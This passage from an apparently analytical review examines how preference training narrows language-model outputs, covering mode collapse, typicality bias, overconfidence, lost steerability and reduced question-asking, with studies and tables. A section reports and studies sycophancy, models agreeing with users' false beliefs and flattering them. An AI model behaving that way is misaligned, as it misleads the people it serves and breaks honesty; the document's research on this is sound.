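In the other situation, which is typical of training on problems with checkable solutions, answers earn equal rewards but start with unequal probabilities. If a model solves a problem by algebra 15 times as often as by geometry, and both solutions earn full marks, the optimum still favours algebra by 15 to 1. Changing $\beta$ doesn't affect this ratio. Training here neither reduces nor increases the variety among correct answers, so "collapse" is a little misleading.

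GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned the same reward. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. In theory, equal rewards should have left the odds between 1 and 2 unchanged at the optimum.

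### Narrowing during training

The path that training takes can narrow a model's answers even where the optimum would not. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study a simplified learner that picks from a fixed list of outcomes and adjusts its probabilities in infinitely small steps to raise its average reward. They prove that the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

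$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A a_A - p_B a_B$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward at that moment.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer A half of the time, an equally correct answer B a quarter of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.75, and A and B each have an advantage of 0.25. But the model samples A twice as often as B, so training reinforces A twice as often and A's lead grows. As it grows, A gets a larger share of the reinforcement.

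The drift in this example slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantages of A and B shrink. If every outcome earned the same reward, the equation would give no drift. Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as unavoidable even when rewards are equal, but their proof supports this only if the good outcomes also have worse ones to displace.

They also state that the equation holds whatever KL penalty or entropy bonus developers add, but the proof covers only the objective without these terms. With a KL penalty and complete training, the model would end at $\pi^*$, where A and B are back at their original odds of 2 to 1. Elsewhere, they describe the penalty as opposing the collapse and needing careful tuning, a claim that is easier to defend. When $\beta$ is very small, the penalty may be too weak to restore the balance before training stops. That could explain why nearly all of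 GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on a single number.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by thirty-five routes and the other by seven. The program discovered both early in training but ended up going to the one with more routes almost 100% of the time, even though its objective included an entropy bonus. An answer that a model can phrase in many ways may have a similar advantage over one it can phrase in only a few.

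Sinha and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemma-3 4B, on puzzles with several valid hypotheses, such as working out which causal diagrams fit a set of observations. Any valid hypothesis earned the full reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the model's samples covered 16% of the valid causal diagrams, 32% of the valid three-dimensional structures, and 10% of the valid logical expressions. With a version of the algorithm that gave rare outcomes more reward, they covered 44%, 90% and 61%. So the model could give much more varied answers than it did after ordinary training. But the study compared only training methods, so these figures don't show how varied the model's answers were before training.

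Neither the grid world nor the puzzles involved human judgement, so they are good evidence that optimising a reward can narrow a model's answers, whatever the source of the reward.

### Is this really a collapse?

A defender of RLHF could object that the optimum still gives a positive probability to every answer the reference model could give, as long as the rewards are finite, so it has not literally collapsed. GX-Chen and colleagues themselves show that both forms of the penalty can have an optimum with several peaks if $\beta$ is large enough.

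This objection is sound at the upper end of the usual range of $\beta$ but has little force at the lower end. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred answers use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the solution. If the two approaches start out equally likely, a model at the optimum with $\beta$ at 0.1 uses coordinates about once in 59 attempts, which gives it an 82% chance of using them at least once in 100 attempts. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it uses them about once in $4 \times 10^{17}$ attempts.

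In principle, the judges' original split can still be recovered from the model that favours an answer by 4,800 to 1. Raising the probability of every complete answer to the power 0.1 and rescaling the results would return the odds to 7 to 3. Ordinary temperature sampling cannot do this accurately, because it adjusts the probability of one token at a time. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a DPO model to 1.4, its short stories became more varied but also started to contain strings that were not words.

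Real training also only approximates the optimum, so the odds in an actual model may be less extreme than the formula predicts, or more extreme, as they were with the numbers 1 and 2. We have to measure actual models to find out how much variety they lose.

### How small preferences grow

The odds between two answers that start out equally likely depend on how the judges split and on the strength of the penalty:

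| Judges' split | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 52 to 48 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 3,000 to 1 |
| 60 to 40 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 |
| 70 to 30 | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 | $6 \times 10^{36}$ to 1 |

The judges' preferences determine which answer becomes more likely, and by how much depends on the training objective. Slocum and colleagues suggest that an optimally trained model would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people had no strong preference between them. An exact tie would leave the words' relative odds unchanged, but exact ties are rare, and with a weak penalty a split of 52 to 48 is enough to make one word almost disappear. A bias too slight to notice in a single comparison can therefore have a large effect on the trained model if it points in the same direction across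 many comparisons.

### Familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that judges have a typicality bias, a systematic preference for text that feels familiar. They relate it to well-established findings in cognitive psychology and report that they confirmed it in preference datasets. The main result, as summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), is that when two answers are equally correct, annotators tend to favour the one that is more probable under a base model.

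If judges were indifferent between equally good answers, the training objective would leave the relative odds of those answers unchanged. Typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, always shifts those odds towards the answers that were already more common.

A simple way to represent the bias is to add a bonus to the reward, equal to a small number $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the answer's starting probability. The optimum then becomes proportional to

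$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_0(y)/\beta}$$

where $r_0$ is the reward without the bonus. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1, and that one of two equally good answers is twice as probable as the other at the start. The bonus shifts the judges from an even split to about 52 to 48. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training then increases the odds from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it increases them to about 2,000 to 1.

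This is probably the best argument that human feedback makes models more imitative, since the judges in effect reward answers for resembling ordinary text. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help because, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, a reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would also capture their preference for conventional answers.

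The evidence leaves some doubt about why judges prefer such answers. Text that a base model finds probable may also be clearer or better organised, and comparing equally correct answers doesn't rule this out. A judge who prefers a plain explanation to a convoluted one may be choosing it for its clarity rather than its familiarity. The effect on variety would be the same, but the preference would be harder to call a bias.

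The results of Slocum and colleagues show that unbiased disagreement is enough to narrow a model's answers. Typicality bias may well have a central role in mode collapse, as *Verbalized Sampling* claims, but it mainly explains why the remaining answers are so often conventional.

### Agreement with the user

Judges also favour answers that agree with the person asking. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to win, and that optimising against a model of these preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. Agreement still predicted winning after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update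 to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering.

Evidence that judges like agreement doesn't show how much of a model's sycophancy comes from the judges and how much from optimisation. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) separate the two, first treating the reward as fixed and asking what optimising it does. At the optimum, a model agrees with a user's false belief more often than it did before optimisation exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the correcting ones. This follows from the formula for $\pi^*$.

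The size of the change also depends on the starting model, and training increases sycophancy most where that model was already undecided. Suppose the starting model agrees with a particular false belief 20% of the time, and judges prefer agreement to correction by 55 to 45. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and so do all correcting ones, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the trained model agrees 65% of the time. If the starting model had agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the same training would raise this to about 7 in 1,000.

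Shapira and colleagues then ask which human preferences lead to such a reward. When optimisation is weak, the answer depends on the average logarithm of the judges' odds over all pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, so a simple majority for agreement is not enough. Suppose judges prefer the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, where it endorses something outrageous. The average then favours correction, even though agreement wins most of the comparisons. Under strong optimisation, agreement can still win in such a case, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, and a few exceptionally well-received flattering answers can outweigh all the others.

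Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They turned factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA into prompts where the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, or challenged the model's answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

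They also tested whether these scores predict behaviour. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version.

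These results support the claim that optimisation amplifies an existing preference for agreement rather than creating one. They are less informative about human judges, because developers may have trained public reward models partly on other models' judgements, and a reward model can make mistakes that no judge made. The answers also came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what it would say without those instructions. On 60 to 70% of the prompts, the reward did not favour agreement, even though the user pushed for it.

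Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with the user. The answer may seem more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, the bias toward agreement should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this conjecture.

Sycophancy narrows a model's answers in a way that measures of output diversity can miss. A sycophantic model may give opposite answers to two users with opposite views, so its answers look varied across users, but neither user hears a possibility they hadn't already thought of. The model agrees with the owner of the washing machine that the motor has burned out, and it would also agree with someone who blamed the drain.

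### Confidence

A confident tone may help an answer win comparisons too. A labeller who cannot check a claim has to judge it by how it reads, and a hedged answer can look weaker. But this is only a plausible guess. Testing it would require pairs of answers that differ only in how certain they sound.

Slocum and colleagues studied another kind of confidence, the probability a model gives to the answer it chooses. In a well-calibrated model, for example, answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The training objective tends to spoil calibration even when judges don't care about tone, because it turns a 70–30 split into near certainty.

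They took a version of the open model Mistral-7B that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and trained it further with DPO on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of preferences from AI systems. They then gave it multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and compared the probabilities it assigned to its answers with how often they were right. After DPO, the model was significantly worse calibrated. When they trained on the same preferences but gave more weight to entropy, calibration was better than at the start, and accuracy stayed about the same.

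Only the objective changed between these versions, so the objective must account for much of the overconfidence. A human preference for confident language cannot explain it, because no humans judged the answers.

In the washing machine example, if 70 of 100 judges thought the motor was to blame and 30 suspected the drain, a model at the optimum with $\beta$ at 0.1 would name the motor 99.98% of the time. Nobody could tell from its answers that the judges disagreed, or that it would be worth asking whether there was water left in the drum.

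## Do models lose variety at the preference stage?

Early measurements suggested that they do. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned only from example summaries, through SFT. Another went through SFT and then RLHF, with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons and $\beta$ set at 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version. The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning, than the SFT version's.

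Other results in the same study were weaker. A measure of how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another showed no meaningful difference between the two versions. Initial experiments with models trained to follow instructions also showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. The SFT model in those experiments had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, so it may already have picked up some of that model's uniformity, which could also explain the lack of difference.

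They also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, sampling 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest score. Across different posts, the summaries chosen this way were about as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's own, or more so, whereas the RLHF model's were slightly less varied. Both methods used a reward model, so its scores alone can't explain the difference.

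When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, the model performed worse, as expected, but its answers to the same prompt also became less varied. The formula for the optimal policy implies that they should become more varied.

The RLHF model did better than the SFT model on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-4, as judge, rated its summaries of news articles above the SFT model's, although both models had trained only on Reddit posts. On instructions with several steps, which were even less like the training data, the RLHF model's performance dropped much less than the SFT model's. On milder changes, the two dropped about equally. A model that only copied its examples probably wouldn't handle new kinds of input so well, so this is some evidence against the view that RLHF teaches imitation. But *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) later found that SFT can match or exceed reinforcement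 learning on decision-making benchmarks if its examples include varied prompts and written-out reasoning. Some of RLHF's advantage may therefore come from the narrow examples used to train the SFT model.

The study did not measure how varied the base model's answers were, so it can't show how much variety was lost before RLHF began.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, included the base model. They used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training. The 13 checkpoints they tested have 7 billion parameters each. One is the base model, and the others belong to three lines:

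- The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, then went through DPO and RLVR. Its three checkpoints reason in writing before they answer.
- The Instruct line went through the same kinds of training, but its SFT data came from more sources and left out the reasoning. It also has three checkpoints.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RLVR.

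The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model gave 16 answers to each prompt. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

Their main measure is how much the answers differ in meaning. A separate language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average distance between the lists across all 120 possible pairs of the 16 answers. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they have little to do with one another. "The motor has burned out" and "your washing machine needs a new motor" would be close together, despite their different wording.

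The table shows how much each stage changed this score on average, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT accounts for the largest loss of diversity in both lines that had it. DPO made little difference to the Think line, but it removed more than a third of the remaining diversity in the Instruct line.

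Changes in diversity vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced diversity by 63 points on a test of predicting what a program will do, and by 53 and 44 points on two sets of news summaries. It reduced diversity by only 9 points on stories and 11 on questions about contested values, where SFT had already removed 49 and 65 points respectively. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased diversity by 21 points, and RLVR then reduced it by 37. Researchers would therefore probably blame preference training if they studied only news summaries, but SFT if they studied only stories.

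The choice of measure matters just as much. On stories, the Think line's semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The models were writing much the same stories in more varied language. A study that measured only word sequences would have reported a large gain in diversity. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also separates variety in a model's predictions for each token from variety in its complete outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

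Written reasoning does not seem to be the main cause of the loss. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without it, diversity stayed about the same on most tasks. But the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled on all three sets of summaries, while their quality fell sharply. This contradicts the researchers' statement that diversity did not recover on any task.

### What the stages can and cannot tell us

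The Instruct line's history is more complicated than its row suggests, because its SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, not from the base model. Diversity fell from 100% to 38% in the first round of SFT, then rose to 62% in the second, when the model trained on examples from more sources. DPO then lowered it to 39%, one point above its level after the first round.

The rise from 38% to 62% shows that SFT does not always narrow a model's answers. Two teachers from similar backgrounds may solve most problems in similar ways, and a model that copies them closely will too. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using examples from several different models when variety matters. They add that broader examples may only delay the loss of variety, since both lines ended with about the same diversity.

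Training for too long on the same examples can have a similar effect. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared two SFT models, neither of which had been through preference training. The first was moderately trained, and the second was trained until it reproduced its examples almost perfectly. The second model's token entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability when choosing each token, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the first. It solved slightly more mathematics problems in one attempt (15.8% against 15.2%), but extra attempts raised its score by only 11.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the first model.

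DPO reduced variety much more in the Instruct line than in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues think this is because the Think model's answers were already so similar to one another. The preferred and rejected answers in a pair would then both be close to what the model usually wrote, so DPO would change the model little. This is plausible, but the preference data also differed. The Instruct line trained on about 260,000 pairs, including longer conversations and pairs that GPT models had judged, whereas the Think line trained on about 200,000 without these additions. Separating the two explanations would require training both models on the same pairs.

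The study is also only indirect evidence about human feedback. The preference pairs were not simply human judgements, and neither DPO nor the RLVR stage, which had no KL penalty, is RLHF. The 23-point loss comes from DPO on one set of pairs, so RLHF with human judges could have a larger or smaller effect.

The 93% for the RL-Zero models is even harder to interpret, because most of them had not improved much. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Training that barely changes a model's performance should leave most of its variety intact. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), RLVR on mathematics reduced answer diversity considerably more than SFT did.

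### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Losing variety isn't bad if the lost answers were wrong. To find out how much of the loss came from dropping wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If the model has only stopped making mistakes, diversity should fall among all the answers but stay the same among the correct ones. If it has also stopped using some good solutions, both measures should fall.

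They report that 83.4% of the drop in variety remains among correct answers on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit. The share is 57 to 64% in mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. On HumanEval, another programming test, it is less than 10%, so nearly all the lost variety there came from programs that did not work.

I would not rely on these exact percentages. On MBPP, the average distance between answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model, while the distance between correct answers fell from 0.196 to 0.064. The second drop is 65% of the first, not 38%. The same calculation gives 62% for the Instruct line on MBPP, and on IFEval it gives 95% for Think and 91% for Instruct. With either set of figures, a much larger share of the narrowing affected correct answers on IFEval than on HumanEval.

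The comparison of correct answers also covers different problems for different models, because the distance between correct answers can be measured only on problems a model solves at least twice. The base model solves fewer, and presumably easier, problems than the final models do. Easy problems often have one obvious solution, so the base model's correct answers may look less varied than they would on the full set.

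A model that has lost variety benefits less when a user samples many answers and chooses the most common one. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt, and choosing its most common answer out of 16 raised this to 80%. The same procedure raised the Think model's accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4%, partly because it had less room to improve. But Karouzos and colleagues found a similar difference between two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The model with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 percentage points from choosing the most common answer, and the other gained 7.

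Voting doesn't help when most of the answers contain the same mistake. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the most common answer was right less often than a single answer. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the 16 fell from 28.5% for the base model to 24.0% after the Instruct line's SFT, 20.8% after DPO and 19.6% after RLVR, so even someone who could pick out the right answer would have done worse with the trained models.

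The step from SFT to DPO in the Instruct line is also a small test of whether preference training adds new solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent. On HumanEval, DPO raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 63.4% to 73.3%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 96.3% to 97.0%. Before DPO, the model could already solve nearly all the problems within 16 attempts. This is what we would expect from the transmission argument, but scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference, and Olmo's training data overlap with HumanEval.

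On geometry problems, DPO lowered the model's success rate from 26.5% to 23.0% in one attempt and from 61.0% to 54.9% in 16 attempts. The model lost correct solutions without becoming more reliable. However, a solution that either model produces once in a thousand attempts would probably not appear in only 16.

### Stories and poems

Stories show the trade-off between quality and variety most clearly. Karouzos and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to compare the models' stories with the base model's. The final Think and Instruct models each won more than 97% of the comparisons. But by a measure that counts near-duplicates as one, their 16 stories for a prompt contained only about 2.6 different stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model.

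Most of the gain in win rate and most of the loss of diversity happened during SFT. After that stage alone, the two lines already won 93% and 97% of the comparisons and had lost about half of their diversity. DPO then raised the win rates by a few points at most and lowered diversity by another 6 to 9 points. At least in this model family, preference training made the stories only slightly more uniform.

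The win rates do not show that the stories were more original. A base model is not trained to follow prompts, so its stories are easy to beat, and the judge was a language model that may favour conventional writing. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked people to judge poems. In their small contest, the judges found the base models' poems the most original in every case, while the tuned models' poems were more pleasant but less original. The two studies are compatible because readers can prefer less surprising writing.

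Labellers who reward poems for being pleasant will make original ones rarer, but the same labellers might recognise originality if asked to judge it. In that case, the loss would come from what developers ask them to reward.

Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind*, which found highly homogeneous outputs from tuned models of many families and sizes. This uniformity is therefore unlikely to be limited to Olmo or Llama. But the paper studied finished models, which have usually been through several stages of training, so we can't tell from its result alone which stage is responsible.

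### Games that reward unpredictability

West and Potts provide stronger evidence about preference training, using tasks where unpredictability is an advantage. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, including the Tülu 3 versions released after SFT, after DPO, and after the full recipe.

In the simplest task, each model had to choose a whole number from 0 to 10 at random. The tuned models' choices were less varied than the base model's and more like people's. The base model slightly favoured 7, as people do, and the tuned models favoured it far more, though the version after SFT was the least biased of them. In sequences of ten numbers, the tuned models avoided repeats, as people also do. The base model's sequences most often contained three repeats, as truly random ones do, but the tuned models' sequences most often contained none.

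The models then played two games against a program that knew the probability of each of their moves. In rock paper scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. A predictable player loses both games. The scores below are the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost:

| Version | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
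|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

DPO lowered the score in all four columns. In rock paper scissors, the drop was at least twice as large as the drop from SFT. In hide and seek, SFT lowered the score more, but DPO still lowered it by another 32 to 36 points. Unlike the Instruct line of Olmo 3, these models went through the stages in the usual order, so we can compare each version with the one before it. This is good evidence that a preference stage can make a model more predictable even after SFT has done so, although the method was again DPO and not RLHF.

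The implications for tasks other than games are less clear. Someone who wants random numbers can use a random number generator, and the best solution to a practical problem usually doesn't need to be hard for an opponent to guess.

### More usable answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety has little practical value unless the answers are good, since random tokens would score highest on variety alone. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which described a program's input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. A program counted only if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two programs counted as different only if they returned different results for at least one test input, so renaming variables made no difference.

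Preference-tuned models often scored lower than SFT or base models on ordinary measures of diversity, but they produced more distinct working programs from the same number of attempts. Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which ten work and each does something different, while a tuned model writes 100, of which 90 work and do 45 different things between them. Some of the tuned model's working programs duplicate each other and none of the base model's do, but the tuned model has still produced 45 distinct working programs instead of ten.

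When Shypula and colleagues looked only at working programs, those from preference-tuned models were less varied in what they did. The tuned models came out ahead overall because a much larger share of their programs worked, so their lead doesn't show that preference training makes good answers more varied. They also came out ahead in creative writing, where a language model judged both the quality of the stories and how similar they were.

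This is a serious objection to treating lower diversity as evidence of less exploration. Anyone who has to run the programs to find a useful one would do better with the tuned model. But this advantage comes from reliability, and may disappear if attempts take little compute and faulty programs are easy to discard. With enough attempts, a model that writes a wider range of working programs could overtake one that writes working programs more often but sticks to familiar kinds.

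The comparison doesn't isolate human feedback either. Shypula and colleagues group models by the last training method their developers used, so their reinforcement learning group includes the final versions of Tülu 3, whose last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Llama 2 chat models are their clearest cases of RLHF, but these have a different developer and different training data from the SFT and DPO models they are compared with.

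### Changed habits and lost abilities

A model that always gives the same kind of answer may still be able to give others when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish "default collapse", in which one perspective dominates a model's ordinary answers, from a loss of steerability, in which the model can no longer adopt another perspective on request. For example, a model that recommends meat dishes by default is easy to correct if it will switch to vegan ones for a vegan user, but much less useful if it keeps recommending meat.

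They studied both effects by training models towards one side of a cultural disagreement. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, such as putting individual freedom first or putting the group first. They used one side's answers as examples for SFT, and always marked those answers as preferred for DPO and RLHF. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of six such disagreements and saved checkpoints during training.

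The trained side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers, including on topics absent from training and in answers they wrote in their own words. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the opposite side when instructed to. Weakening the KL penalty worsened this decline in both RLHF and DPO. When a model failed to follow the instruction on a multiple-choice question, it chose the trained side regardless of which side it had been told to take. The ability lasted longer in free writing but eventually declined there too.

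When models failed, they usually also could not tell which of the two options expressed the requested view. Less often, a model could identify the right option but still chose the other. Further SFT on recognising the options restored much of the lost steerability with little change to the model's ordinary preferences. The knowledge was probably still in the model, since such limited training would hardly have restored it otherwise.

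These experiments show that training can damage a model's ability to produce alternatives as well as its tendency to produce them. Counting the model's ordinary answers would not reveal the damage to its ability. The experiments are much less informative about how far this has happened in commercial chatbots, because Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training signal one-sided, whereas developers train for many aims at once. SFT caused the same damage as RLHF and DPO, so the signal's one-sidedness appears to matter more than whether it consists of examples or preferences.

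### Variety and new hypotheses

Producing varied answers is only loosely related to forming new hypotheses. A model can pick numbers at random without forming any hypothesis. The measures in these studies compare a model's answers with one another, not with what people already know, so sixteen clichéd stories can count as varied if they differ enough. Discovery can also occur with little variety afterward: Hopper discovered a backflip and then repeated it every time.

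Measures of variety can also miss hypotheses that appear together in one answer. If all 16 of a model's replies about the washing machine listed every likely cause, their semantic diversity would be close to zero. A model that named one cause at random each time would score much higher, though each reply would be less useful. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that a model could appear collapsed while preserving the views that matter most.

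Low variety is still a disadvantage if the model has stopped producing the right hypothesis, as seems to have happened on some TruthfulQA questions.

A better measure here would count how many of the valid hypotheses a model finds, as Sinha and colleagues did with their causal puzzles. Giving one model those puzzles before and after preference training would show whether it loses hypotheses that fit the evidence or only ones that don't.

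## Do preference-trained models ask fewer questions?

Preference-trained models seem to ask somewhat fewer questions, although the clearest before-and-after evidence comes from small models that are now several years old. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found that preference training made two such models worse at asking questions where a person would have, and that the models asked questions about a sixth to a quarter less often. Later experiments suggest that the training method itself does not cause the drop, because models trained with DPO learned to ask more often when the preference data took the user's reply into account.

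### How often people and models ask

Shaikh and colleagues studied grounding acts, the things people do in conversation to make sure they understand one another. They counted three:

- A *clarification* checks what the other person meant. When a pupil described being the leader of a class, for example, the English teacher asked whether that was like a head girl.
- A *follow-up* asks for more about something already understood. When someone said that colleagues were upset about their leaving for a new job, a supporter asked if they were happy about the job.
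- An *acknowledgement*, such as "I see", signals understanding and asks for nothing.

If someone says their washing machine "stops", asking whether it switches itself off is a clarification, and asking whether water is left in the drum is a follow-up. Acknowledgements are not questions, so a change in how often a model uses them is not evidence of a change in active inquiry.

The researchers took 300 real conversations between people: 100 about emotional support, 100 English lessons, and 100 in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, GPT-3.5 wrote the next message, given the conversation so far and an instruction such as to play a therapist. The researchers then returned to the real conversation for the next turn, so nobody answered the model's questions. GPT-4 labelled each message with at most one act.

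The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act, first for people and then for GPT-3.5:

| Act | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.0 / 11.6 | 8.2 / 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 / 1.1 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 |
| Clarification | 3.1 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act, the mean of 64.3% for follow-ups, 83.4% for acknowledgements and 84.8% for clarifications. Averaging the differences in the table instead gives 48%, 76% and 95%, or 73% overall. The gap is large either way, but in English lessons GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups almost as often as the teachers did.

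The length of the model's messages may explain some of the gap in acknowledgements. An acknowledgement counted only if it was the sole purpose of the message, so "I understand" followed by a paragraph of advice didn't count. The 77.5% figure also comes from comparing people with a finished chatbot, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

### Before and after preference training

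Shaikh and colleagues trained their own copy of Mistral 7B, an open model, to separate the effects of the two stages. They used SFT on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then DPO on UltraFeedback. They saved ten checkpoints during each stage and tested all of them on the emotional support conversations.

Counting questions would not show whether a model asks them at the right moments, so they also measured agreement with the human supporters, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

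$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the model and the person made the same choice, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a supporter and a model each ask a follow-up in 28% of their turns. If the model's follow-ups were placed at random, the two would still match on about 60% of turns. If they match on 80%, kappa is about 0.5. A model that asked a follow-up at every turn would have a kappa of zero.

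More SFT made no measurable difference to agreement. Agreement fell with more DPO on all three acts, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications, an average of −0.79. The evidence is probably weaker than these correlations make it look, because the ten checkpoints come from a single training run and are not independent. DPO also started from the SFT checkpoint that had agreed best with people, and some of that checkpoint's lead may have been luck that would have disappeared anyway.

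Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target either. Two people who worked as therapists or counsellors each wrote the next message in the same conversations, and their kappa for follow-ups was 0.36. The Mistral model scored 0.18 after SFT and 0.15 after DPO.

Mistral's preference data came from AI judges. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human feedback, some with DPO and some with PPO. The PPO version is the closest thing in the study to RLHF with human judges. The table gives the percentage of messages with each act in the emotional support conversations:

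| Writer | Follow-ups | Clarifications | Acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Mistral after SFT | 20.0 | 0.5 | 12.1 |
| Mistral after SFT and DPO | 16.0 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
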